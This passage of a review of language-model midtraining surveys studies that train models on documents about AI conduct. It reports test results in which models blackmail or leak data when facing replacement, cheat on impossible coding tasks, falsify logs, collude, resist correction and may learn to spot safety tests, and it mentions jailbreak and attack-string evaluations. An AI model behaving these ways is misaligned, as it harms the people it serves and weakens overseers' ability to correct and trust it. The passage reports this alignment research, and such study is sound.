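Midtraining on code improved results on code tasks, and midtraining on maths improved results on maths tasks. The other three mixes made almost no difference to any task. Gains were larger when the midtraining text was closer to the fine-tuning data than C4 was, measured by token frequencies. Liu and colleagues conclude that midtraining acts as a bridge, moving the model part of the way towards the fine-tuning data so that it needs less change later. Conversations about ethical dilemmas use ordinary English, so their token frequencies are not very different from those of web text. But token frequencies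 don't measure differences in what texts say, so the result is only weak evidence that midtraining on documents about good conduct would have little effect.

Midtraining also worked better than continued pretraining on only specialised text. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on code was 2.134 after midtraining with 20 per cent code and 2.219 after continued pretraining on code alone. The loss on C4 was 5.079 after midtraining, 5.369 after continued pretraining and 5.254 for the control. Midtraining therefore led to less forgetting than the control, and continued pretraining led to more. Midtraining had the same advantage with maths data and in the 70-million-parameter model.

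However, the two models in the code comparison differed in more than whether they used replay. Midtraining began after 12.6 billion tokens, while continued pretraining began after 83 billion. Continued pretraining used about 45 billion tokens of code, and midtraining used about 23 billion. Midtraining was more effective with about half as much code, but its earlier start may explain part of the advantage.

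In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues varied both the starting point and the share of code. Of the combinations they tried, 80 per cent code from an early start gave the lowest loss on code. When code started after 105 billion tokens, however, a mixture with 80 per cent code did much worse than one with 10 per cent. Raising the share did not make up for a later start. Results worsened from 10 per cent code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20 per cent at 63 billion, to 30 per cent at 84 billion, even though the two later starts each supplied about 13 billion tokens of code and the first supplied fewer than 9 billion.

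Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less plastic, or less able to adapt, as pretraining goes on. A falling learning rate could also explain the disadvantage of adding documents late. They used a cosine schedule, and an ordinary one falls to less than a fifth of its peak by 105 billion of 128 billion tokens. They did not try other schedules, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. If the learning rate is mainly responsible, keeping it high until the model has trained on the documents would remove much of the disadvantage.

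Introducing new data early can work better than introducing it late, even though models retain late data better. Bergsma and colleagues moved a fixed block of text around and measured the loss at the end of pretraining, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the new text in the mix from its starting point to the end, so an early start also included late data. Kotha and Liang tested a combination of early and late data. Putting part of the target data in the first stage raised the gain over ordinary midtraining from 1.9 to 2.5 times for maths and from 2.1 to 4.8 times for instructions, but added nothing for code.

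### From Llama 3 to Olmo 3

Late insertion became common in 2024. Blakeney and colleagues published *Does Your Data Spark Joy?* that year, on the gains from giving specialised domains a larger share of the data at the end of training. Llama 3 also came out then, as did MiniCPM, a family of small models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Midtraining has no standard length. Liu and colleagues cite models in which it took from 2 to 20 per cent of all training.

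Olmo 3 is a recent open recipe. Its 100 billion tokens of midtraining text divide as follows.

| Material | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27 |
| Code | 20 |
| Synthetic maths | 19 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14 |
| Written-out reasoning | 8 |
| Instructions | 6 |
| Academic PDFs | 5 |

The web pages and PDFs, about a third of the total, keep the mix close to the pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues took most of the web pages from the best tenth of that text. The instructions and reasoning resemble post-training data, but they also improve the base model. Adding them to an intermediate version of the mix raised the model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with gains in every group of tests.

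The team reached this mix through five rounds of full-length trials, each adding sources that had done well in shorter runs. They also fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the base model's improvements survived fine-tuning. Between the first round and the last, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 before fine-tuning and, on a different set of tests, from 35.2 to 37.3 after it. At the speed given earlier, one 100-billion-token trial with the 7-billion model takes about 3,600 GPU-hours, compared with 214,000 for its pretraining.

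### How it goes wrong

If the new material takes too large a share, the model loses abilities the developer was not trying to change. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with two lopsided mixes. One favoured maths, code and reasoning and left out questions and instructions. Compared with the final mix, it raised the maths score from 57 to 61 but lowered the score for open-ended questions from 73 to 66. The other left out maths, code and reasoning, which lowered the maths score to 28 without improving the score for open-ended questions. A developer who tests only the target behaviour would miss such losses.

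Changing the data too suddenly can also disturb training. Some models in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. When maths data was added abruptly, there was a spike in the measure of how unevenly the model used those parts. Raising the share of maths gradually largely prevented the spike.

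Repeating documents too often causes overfitting, in which the model learns those particular documents at the expense of the general pattern. Kotha and Liang found that beyond a certain number of repeats, the loss on unseen text from the target domain rose. A developer can detect this by measuring the loss on documents kept out of training. Some repetition is normal, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the team used its maths data twice in a 100-billion-token mix and four times in a 300-billion-token one.

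The formatting of inserted data can do more damage than its content. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a base model on example conversations that used special markers to separate speakers, the model began to produce those markers in its answers. Its score on a school maths test fell from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Similar formatting in ordinary text caused only a small drop. The team removed the markers and separated messages with blank lines instead.

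Test questions in the training text can make a change look more effective than it is, especially near the end of training, when a model memorises most strongly. The Olmo 3 team found complete sets of test questions in some public datasets. When they removed the questions and retrained the model, several scores fell but others did not change. Synthetic documents that describe a safety test's scenario carry the same risk.

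Without a control branch, a developer may credit the inserted documents with gains that come from further training or from lowering the learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues report that one synthetic maths dataset raised the score on a competition maths test by 18.5 points, but they compared the model with the checkpoint before annealing, so ordinary web text might have produced part of that gain. They did train a control on web text when they tested a set of questions made from Reddit posts, and the model trained on the questions scored about 3 points higher than the control on a general-knowledge test.

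Even a good control leaves some uncertainty, because identical branches finish with different scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran the midtraining of their 32-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds. The results differed by 1.3 points on the maths tests overall and by about 3 points on one of them. Averaging the two models' weights produced a model that scored better than either. A developer who sees a gap of only two points between the branch with the new documents and the control should repeat both branches before running a full round of post-training.

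## What midtraining on alignment documents has achieved

Adding data late in training reliably improves a model's maths and code, but its effect on behaviour is less certain. In alignment midtraining, developers train a base model on documents about how AI systems behave, or should behave, before post-training. Three studies from the first five months of 2026 reached different conclusions about whether this works. Tice and colleagues found a large improvement, most of which remained after post-training. A team at Anthropic cut misbehaviour on the email-agent test from more than half of cases to a few per cent. OpenAI found little effect outside tests that resembled the documents.

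### Documents about AI systems that behave well

Tice and colleagues tested an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. Science fiction and safety research on the web contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text may associate AI systems with such behaviour, and then behave that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

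The team removed text about AI from one model's training data and added new text to the data of two others. A blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data for removal, and they replaced it with other web text. For the added text, they had language models generate roughly 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The documents for each scenario are written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or film summaries. Each document describes an AI that acts well when faced with a similar choice, and explains why the AI avoided the alternative.

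The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

| Change to the training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even though the new documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training tokens. The benefit extended to scenarios without matching documents, but these differed only modestly from the scenarios with them, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar themes. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since extra documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on the second set.

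Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, the model with good examples throughout its training chose the harmful action 13.2 per cent of the time. The model that had read them only in the final billion tokens, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, did so 15.2 per cent of the time. With one training run for each, this two-point gap is no reason to prefer including the examples throughout. Both models did far better than the ordinary model. Even when a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples throughout.

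Post-training made that last model slightly worse than the base model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety conversations, which mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests.

Some benchmark scores changed by more than the average loss of 2 to 4 points. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the ordinary model scored 53 per cent, the model with documents throughout scored 51, and both models with later documents scored 47. On school maths, the scores were 35 for the ordinary model, 30 with documents throughout, and 37 and 36 with later documents. Each condition had only one run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a developer who chooses late insertion should check factual knowledge as well as the average.

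The study's main weakness is its two-option test. The team included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would know the format. Midtraining on the documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data.

### Explaining the principles before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model the wrong lesson even from a good example conversation, because the conversation shows what an assistant did but often not why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this problem using a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Before fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

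In the first experiment, the fine-tuning conversations expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The team wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

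Because the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the documents. The team repeated the experiment with four random seeds, which few studies of midtraining have done. But the cheese data fitted both values equally well, so the later training did not oppose what the model had learned from the documents.

For a more serious test, Li and colleagues used scenarios from the email-agent study, in which a model about to be replaced can leak company data or endanger an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. The spec also borrows from Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for two open Qwen models, and its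 middle row shows the results for a version of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to matching the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3, fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement.

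The cheese experiment started from base models, but the agent experiment started from finished chat models, to test whether the method would help models like those already in use. The result is encouraging for outsiders, who often have no other starting point. Google DeepMind's team, which adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, had suspected that starting from a fine-tuned model contributed to its early failures. However, the agent experiment followed the documents only with fine-tuning on the same spec, so it does not show whether the effect would survive a full round of post-training.

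Li and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning data the documents could replace. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times as many if the examples included written-out reasoning.

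Midtraining on the documents reduces the number of fine-tuning examples needed, but not necessarily the total amount of text. If an example averages 500 tokens, 80,000 examples contain about as much text as the documents. With the largest number of examples tested, Qwen3 models fine-tuned with written-out reasoning did about as well as those also trained on the documents. Both scored too close to zero for the test to distinguish them. Large developers can easily produce this many examples, so the documents are worthwhile for them only if they improve behaviour on harder tests. Li and colleagues agree that harder tests are needed.

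A further experiment compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour. Models sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful act, most often when trained on the bare rules. Qwen2.5 did this at a rate of 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

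### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a much more capable model, comparing copies trained on the good examples, the bad examples or neither. The added stage used only these documents, with no replay of earlier training data. Later training used maths, code and reasoning problems, with a good deal of reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety data because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

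The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the scenarios without matching documents. All three models chose the better action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, which left less room for improvement.

The pattern mostly did not hold in seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules, deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to remove safety checks. On five of the seven, the model trained on text about good AI and the model trained on text about bad AI scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on text about bad AI did better than the one trained on text about good AI.

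OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for such results, but suggest that documents about either good or bad AI conduct may make the subject more prominent in the model, so it learns good behaviour more quickly during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues saw something similar when their model trained on extra examples of bad conduct behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one.

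The agent tests checked whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that it could not solve honestly, such as those with impossible running-time requirements. On average, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did best in tests of collusion between agents and of falsified logs, and worst in a test of checking long documents.

The blackmail test is an exception to these negative results, and it is also the easiest test on which to compare the studies. OpenAI included a slightly adapted version among its chat tests. The models trained on extra documents, one on examples of good AI behaviour and the other on examples of misbehaviour, both did substantially better than the model without them, and the one trained on good examples did best. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements on related tests.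 The three teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since much of OpenAI's negative evidence comes from tests that the others did not run. But because the documents about misbehaving AI also helped, some of the gain did not come from the good example. OpenAI's researchers also warn that the documents might only make a model better at recognising a safety test.

### How later training weakens the effect

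*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) examined what happens when later training fits the documents less closely. It used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow the Charter, a set of rules that favours qualified crews who have had the least work, or pick the cheapest crew.

The team trained base models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, mixed half and half with text from Olmo 3's midtraining. They then trained each model on 100 million tokens of ordinary conversation and 8,192 worked assignments. In every assignment, the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the Charter, so the examples fitted both motives, as the cheese preferences had. The team then tested the models on assignments where the two motives led to different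 crews.

The cheese result also appeared at this larger scale. After training on 190 million tokens of documents, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time if the documents described Charter-followers, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if they described profit-seekers.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Across model sizes and document quantities, the make-up of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the number of documents.

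This is understandable because the other 98 per cent of the assignments fitted either motive, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which one to follow, and they all favoured the same one. Real fine-tuning data will seldom be so one-sided, but conflicting examples weakened the effect even when 10 per cent favoured each motive. A reward for finishing tasks could also push a model steadily in one direction during reinforcement learning.

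A developer might not notice the change by talking to the model. The Charter model that had seen conflicting assignments still knew the Charter and endorsed it about as often as the Charter model that had not, and the two differed only in their decisions.

Baines and colleagues also tried replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the assignments that fitted both motives. They trained the base version of Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat version. With supervised fine-tuning, the Charter documents increased Charter-following by 34 per cent. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was 8 per cent, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned before answering, the documents produced a moderate gain that shrank slightly during reinforcement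 learning. The model's reasoning often discussed the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, before it picked the cheapest crew.

Another experiment tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates, which is one of the main reasons for using documents. All the fine-tuning examples now followed the Charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected the outcome. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time when it had been trained on the Charter documents and 19 per cent when it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, models used the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

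Most conditions in these experiments had only one run. The Charter is also a largely arbitrary procedure, with rules such as breaking ties by a crew's rank in a registry. A model can work out how an honest person would act in a new situation more easily than it can guess a rule about registry ranks, so documents about honesty might generalise better. Baines and colleagues also expect that the large laboratories have more effective methods than the published ones used in these experiments.

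Other recent studies have had similar results. Baines and colleagues report that *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure. They also report that *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that documents could influence what a model learned from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although the result was sensitive to the training settings. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents about compassion gave a Llama 3.1 8B model an advantage that disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

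### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates the cause. The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios about AI, 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Large on two-option questions |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec, 41 million tokens | Examples that follow the spec | Large on the agent test |
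| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of a constitution, and stories | Ordinary conversations; in a separate run, also reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%; gains lasted in the separate run |
| OpenAI | Tice and colleagues' scenarios, 340 million tokens | Maths, code and reasoning, with reinforcement learning | Clear near the documents and on blackmail; none on average in agent tests |
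| Baines and colleagues | Descriptions of a dispatcher, up to 1 billion tokens | Worked assignments | Large if the assignments fit both motives, much weaker if 2% conflict |

One possible explanation is the kind of document. Minder and colleagues distinguish Tice and colleagues' narratives about AI from the documents used by Li and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues, which teach the reasons for good behaviour. Li and colleagues' comparison of specs suggests that reasons help. But Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour significantly using only fictional stories (14 million tokens). Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

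Those stories describe a character's reasoning and state of mind, and many are about ordinary difficult conversations. Tice and colleagues' documents also give reasons, but each set covers one dilemma. What matters may therefore be whether the documents give a general account of how to act or thousands of variations on particular choices. Nobody has yet tested this by training copies of the same model on each kind of document and then training them identically afterwards.

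The fine-tuning that follows midtraining is a better-supported explanation. Li and colleagues got their best results only when they combined documents with matching examples, and OpenAI used none. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, a small change to the examples could undo most of the effect. Matching examples are not strictly necessary, since Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent of cases with a small, general set of conversations, though 19 per cent is still high.

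The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends more on what it rewards than on how long it lasts. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the message of the documents, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct solutions, which had little to do with it. During OpenAI's runs, scores on most chat tests rose in all three models by more than any difference the documents made. Yet on the questions closest to the documents, the model trained on good examples kept its score or lost only a little. Reinforcement learning does not seem to have erased what that model had learned, although the learning did not carry over to most other tests.

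How far the effect of midtraining had to generalise depends on the test. Li and colleagues' agent test differs greatly in format from their fine-tuning examples, because it involves tools and long email threads. Its subject is close to that of their documents, which discuss the fear of replacement that the test is designed to provoke. OpenAI's impossible coding problems have nothing to do with replacement, and training a model to accept being shut down does not in itself teach it to admit that it cannot make a program run fast enough. A fairer trial of the method on those problems would use documents about reporting failure honestly.

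A developer who uses alignment documents should therefore plan them together with the fine-tuning. The documents should explain the principle behind the desired behaviour, and the fine-tuning examples should apply it. The developer should also search the rest of the post-training data for examples that contradict the principle, and test the model's behaviour after reinforcement learning, since a model can still endorse a principle that it no longer follows.

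An experiment to separate the explanations would need six versions of one model. Two would be trained on scenarios, two on explained principles and two on ordinary text. One of each pair would also get matching fine-tuning, and all six would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If that stage matched the ten-day run described earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, it would take about 46,000 GPU-hours for all six, or $81,000 at Tice and colleagues' price. Training a model of that size on 41 million tokens of documents would add less than two GPU-hours. It would be harder to choose a model that is small enough to afford but capable enough for the agent tests. In the smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, which had 4 billion parameters, the documents had no effect at any quantity.

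## What starting early in pretraining adds

Changing a finished model's training text from the start of pretraining requires repeating the whole run. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, starting early lowered the rate of harmful choices by only two points more than adding documents just before post-training. An early start therefore needs some other advantage to justify repeating the run. Its advocates claim that it affects behaviour in more situations, that its effects last longer, and that a model learns values better alongside the facts they apply to. Four studies from 2026 test parts of this case on models of up to 3 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning.

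### The argument for an early start

Pretraining covers far more contexts than any later stage. A few hundred thousand conversations cover only a small part of what a model knows, and Kutasov and colleagues traced the email agent's blackmail to situations missing from the safety data. Adding comments on good conduct to millions of ordinary web pages should leave fewer gaps, because the pages include subjects as varied as medicine, gossip, war history and product reviews.

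Early interventions may last longer if training is path-dependent, meaning that what a model learns early affects how it learns everything afterwards. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in support of this claim. For any single batch, though, the arithmetic of training described earlier favours late data. If early insertion does last longer, it is probably because the developer repeats the material throughout the run or because later learning builds on it.

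In what Marks and colleagues (2026) call the persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of author and character, and post-training then selects and refines one of these personas as the assistant. If the desired persona appears nowhere in the pretraining text, post-training has to assemble it from fragments of other personas, along with whatever values come with those fragments.

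Developers have changed pretraining to shape behaviour before. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained models on text marked with how well it matched human preferences, so that a developer could later request the preferred kind. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that models of about 100 million parameters wrote less toxic text after this training than fine-tuned models did. The recent studies use larger models and test subtler behaviour than toxicity.

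### Getting more from specialised data

The clearest measurements of the effect of early exposure concern knowledge, because researchers can compare models by how well they predict unseen text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. They had 300 million tokens each of music notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry. For some models, they used a field's data only in fine-tuning. For others, they also included it throughout pretraining, as 0.1 to 5 per cent of the tokens. At 5 per cent, pretraining repeated the data about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the field's data, tuning the learning rate and stopping when the loss on unseen text began to rise.

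| Field | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A 1.75-fold saving means that a model with early exposure needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match one trained on 200 billion without it. In proofs, the small model with early exposure did better than a model three times its size without it. Early exposure raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a maths test and 4 on a music theory test, even though the differences in loss look small.

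Baek and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. When a model was fine-tuned on the specialised data alone, its loss on unseen text began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the specialised data is mixed with general text, and a model can make dozens of passes over it before this happens. The model that had already made 33 passes over the music data overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. It also needed less adjustment, so it forgot less general knowledge. Replay, which here meant mixing 10 per cent general text into fine-tuning, improved the model without early exposure, but that model still did much worse than the early model did without replay.

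All these comparisons are with models that were not trained on the specialised data until fine-tuning, so they leave open whether midtraining would have done as well. One experiment with smaller datasets addresses this. The team took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and trained it on 20 billion more, 1 per cent of them music. When they had only 30 million tokens of music to repeat, this worked better than including the music from the start at any share they tried. The late model did better even than the one with the smallest early share, 0.1 per cent of 200 billion tokens, although both were trained on 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the data. With only 3 million tokens of music to repeat, even the late version overfitted badly.

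Baek and colleagues advise developers to add specialised data "as early in training as possible", but their results support this only for datasets that are large enough. Sets of behavioural documents can be small. Those in the model spec experiments totalled 41 million tokens, close to the size at which it was better to add the data later. But synthetic text is cheap, so a developer can usually generate more of it instead of repeating the existing documents.

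The best share of specialised data also depends on the length of the run. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on unseen text as

L(T, δ) = A × T^p + C + G × T^q

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and δ is the share that comes from the specialised data. The first two terms give the loss on the specialised data that the model trains on, which falls because p is negative. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text, which grows with repetition because q is positive. C, G and both exponents depend on δ. For example, q = δ × q₁ + (1 − δ) × q₂, where q₁ is the value for the specialised data and q₂ the value for general text.

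A larger share makes the model learn the field faster but also overfit sooner. With the full music dataset, the best share was 10 per cent for runs under 30 billion tokens, 5 per cent for runs between 30 billion and about 240 billion, and 2 per cent for longer runs. After fitting the formula to runs with shares of up to 5 per cent, the team correctly predicted that a model with 10 per cent would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. With a second formula for the effect of fine-tuning, they could also predict which share would be best after fine-tuning.

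Early exposure can also lower the total cost of training and running a model. An organisation could fine-tune an existing 3-billion-parameter model or pretrain a 1-billion-parameter one on general text and its own data. Pretraining the smaller model costs more than fine-tuning the larger one, but the smaller model costs less to run. Baek and colleagues estimate that it becomes cheaper overall after about a trillion tokens of use. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would reach that total in 100 days.

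These results may not carry over fully to values. In a translation experiment with 160-million-parameter models, the gain from early exposure fell from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent as the ordinary pretraining text included more Japanese, the target language. Web text already contains a lot about honesty and kindness, so early documents on those subjects may add less than ones about a field the web hardly covers.

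### Varying the starting point

Sam and colleagues tested safety data directly, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens each (version 2 of their paper, February 2026). Three of the models received safety data starting 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training and continuing to the end. Before that point, they trained only on text that the team considered safe. A fourth model, labelled 100 per cent, trained only on such text throughout, so it is an example of filtering rather than late insertion.

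The team reused safety data from Maini and colleagues. The data includes harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, it also includes harmful passages with a special token, the warning tag, inserted at a random 5 per cent of positions. The model learns to predict this tag wherever the text is harmful.

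A developer can then use the tag when the model generates text. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely, giving likelier tokens a greater chance. SafeBeam extends ten candidate answers in parallel. It repeatedly checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each candidate, and discards the half where it is most likely. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model under each method.

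| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school maths | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The filtered model was the least safe of the base models under ordinary decoding, which suggests that the safety data helped whatever the starting point. No starting point was best in every case. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it needs the model to link the tag reliably to harmful content, and a longer run gives the model more practice at this. Consistent with this explanation, a linear probe on the models' activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the model that had seen tags from the start. For ordinary decoding, they suggest that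 a model may absorb safety data better once it has learned the basics of language, but they did not test this.

Introducing safety data early did not reduce general ability. When the data was introduced at the start of pretraining, 20 per cent of the way through and 60 per cent of the way through, average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2, 36.7 and 35.6 per cent respectively. Scores on trivia questions were 12.7, 10.0 and 5.8 per cent. Models given safety data earlier were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding.

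An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. The model that began at 0 per cent had safety data in its mix for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion and 240 billion for the models that began later. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that amount alone can't explain the results because the model with the most safety data was not always the safest. This shows that more is not always better, but there could still be an ideal amount that the earliest start exceeded. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of safety tokens, using a higher concentration for models that start later.

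The study also has little bearing on midtraining as developers usually practise it. Every model given safety data started training on it with at least 40 per cent of the run left and continued until the end.

### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Minder and colleagues controlled for the quantity of safety material by adding the same material at different stages. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, adds the short first-person reflections described earlier to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. They selected every document that a classifier rated as harmful and a random sample of the others totalling the same number of tokens, so that the model would not learn to reflect only on harmful text. The classifier raised many false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category and judged 61 per cent of them benign.

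Each reflection interrupts its document at a random point and follows a special marker that also opens the assistant's answers in later conversations. The model cannot use the reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it learns the document as written and, separately, how the assistant would respond to it.

The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Two were trained without reflections, and one of these learned nothing from the harmful documents. Of the other three, one had reflections from the start of pretraining, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both stages. The early and midtraining-only versions learned from the same reflections. All five then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in these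 conversations, guided by the same constitution.

The first test asked the models to choose among four actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. The ordinary model chose it 55 per cent of the time and the early version 67 per cent. The second test used AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas with two options each. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can report them or keep quiet. The team found that many of the dataset's labels for risky actions were wrong, so they used only the dilemmas whose labels two AI reviewers had confirmed. The table shows the early version's lead in percentage points on both tests, at full scale and in a smaller trial.

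| Test | Compared with the ordinary model: 1.7B, then 3B | Compared with midtraining only: 1.7B, then 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky action | 2, then 18 | 4, then 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | 6, then 18 | 7, then 14 |
| All constitution questions | 11, then 12 | 9, then about the same |

At the larger scale, reflections in midtraining alone gave no benefit on the dilemmas. When values conflicted, the early versions also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first, neither of which the constitution mentions. In one category of dilemma, however, the ordinary model was the least likely to resist correction by humans, which is a serious exception for a developer worried about an agent that tries to avoid being replaced.

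Across eight jailbreak tests, all three versions with reflections resisted attacks better than the two without. The midtraining version and the version with reflections at both stages did better than the early one. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent training on reflections strengthens the refusals that fine-tuning then teaches. A developer who mainly wants resistance to jailbreaks would gain nothing from starting early.

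The early advantage grew from 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones, which is the most important result for large developers but also one of the least certain. The larger models had nearly twice as many parameters and five times as many training tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effects of model size and training data. Two scales are also too few to establish a trend. Each version was pretrained only once, and the published confidence intervals cover variation among test questions but not among training runs.

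### The role of matching fine-tuning

The early model's advantage hardly showed until after fine-tuning. When tested on the dilemmas at the end of pretraining, it chose the action that fitted the constitution 52 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily explain. After fine-tuning, the gap was 18 percentage points.

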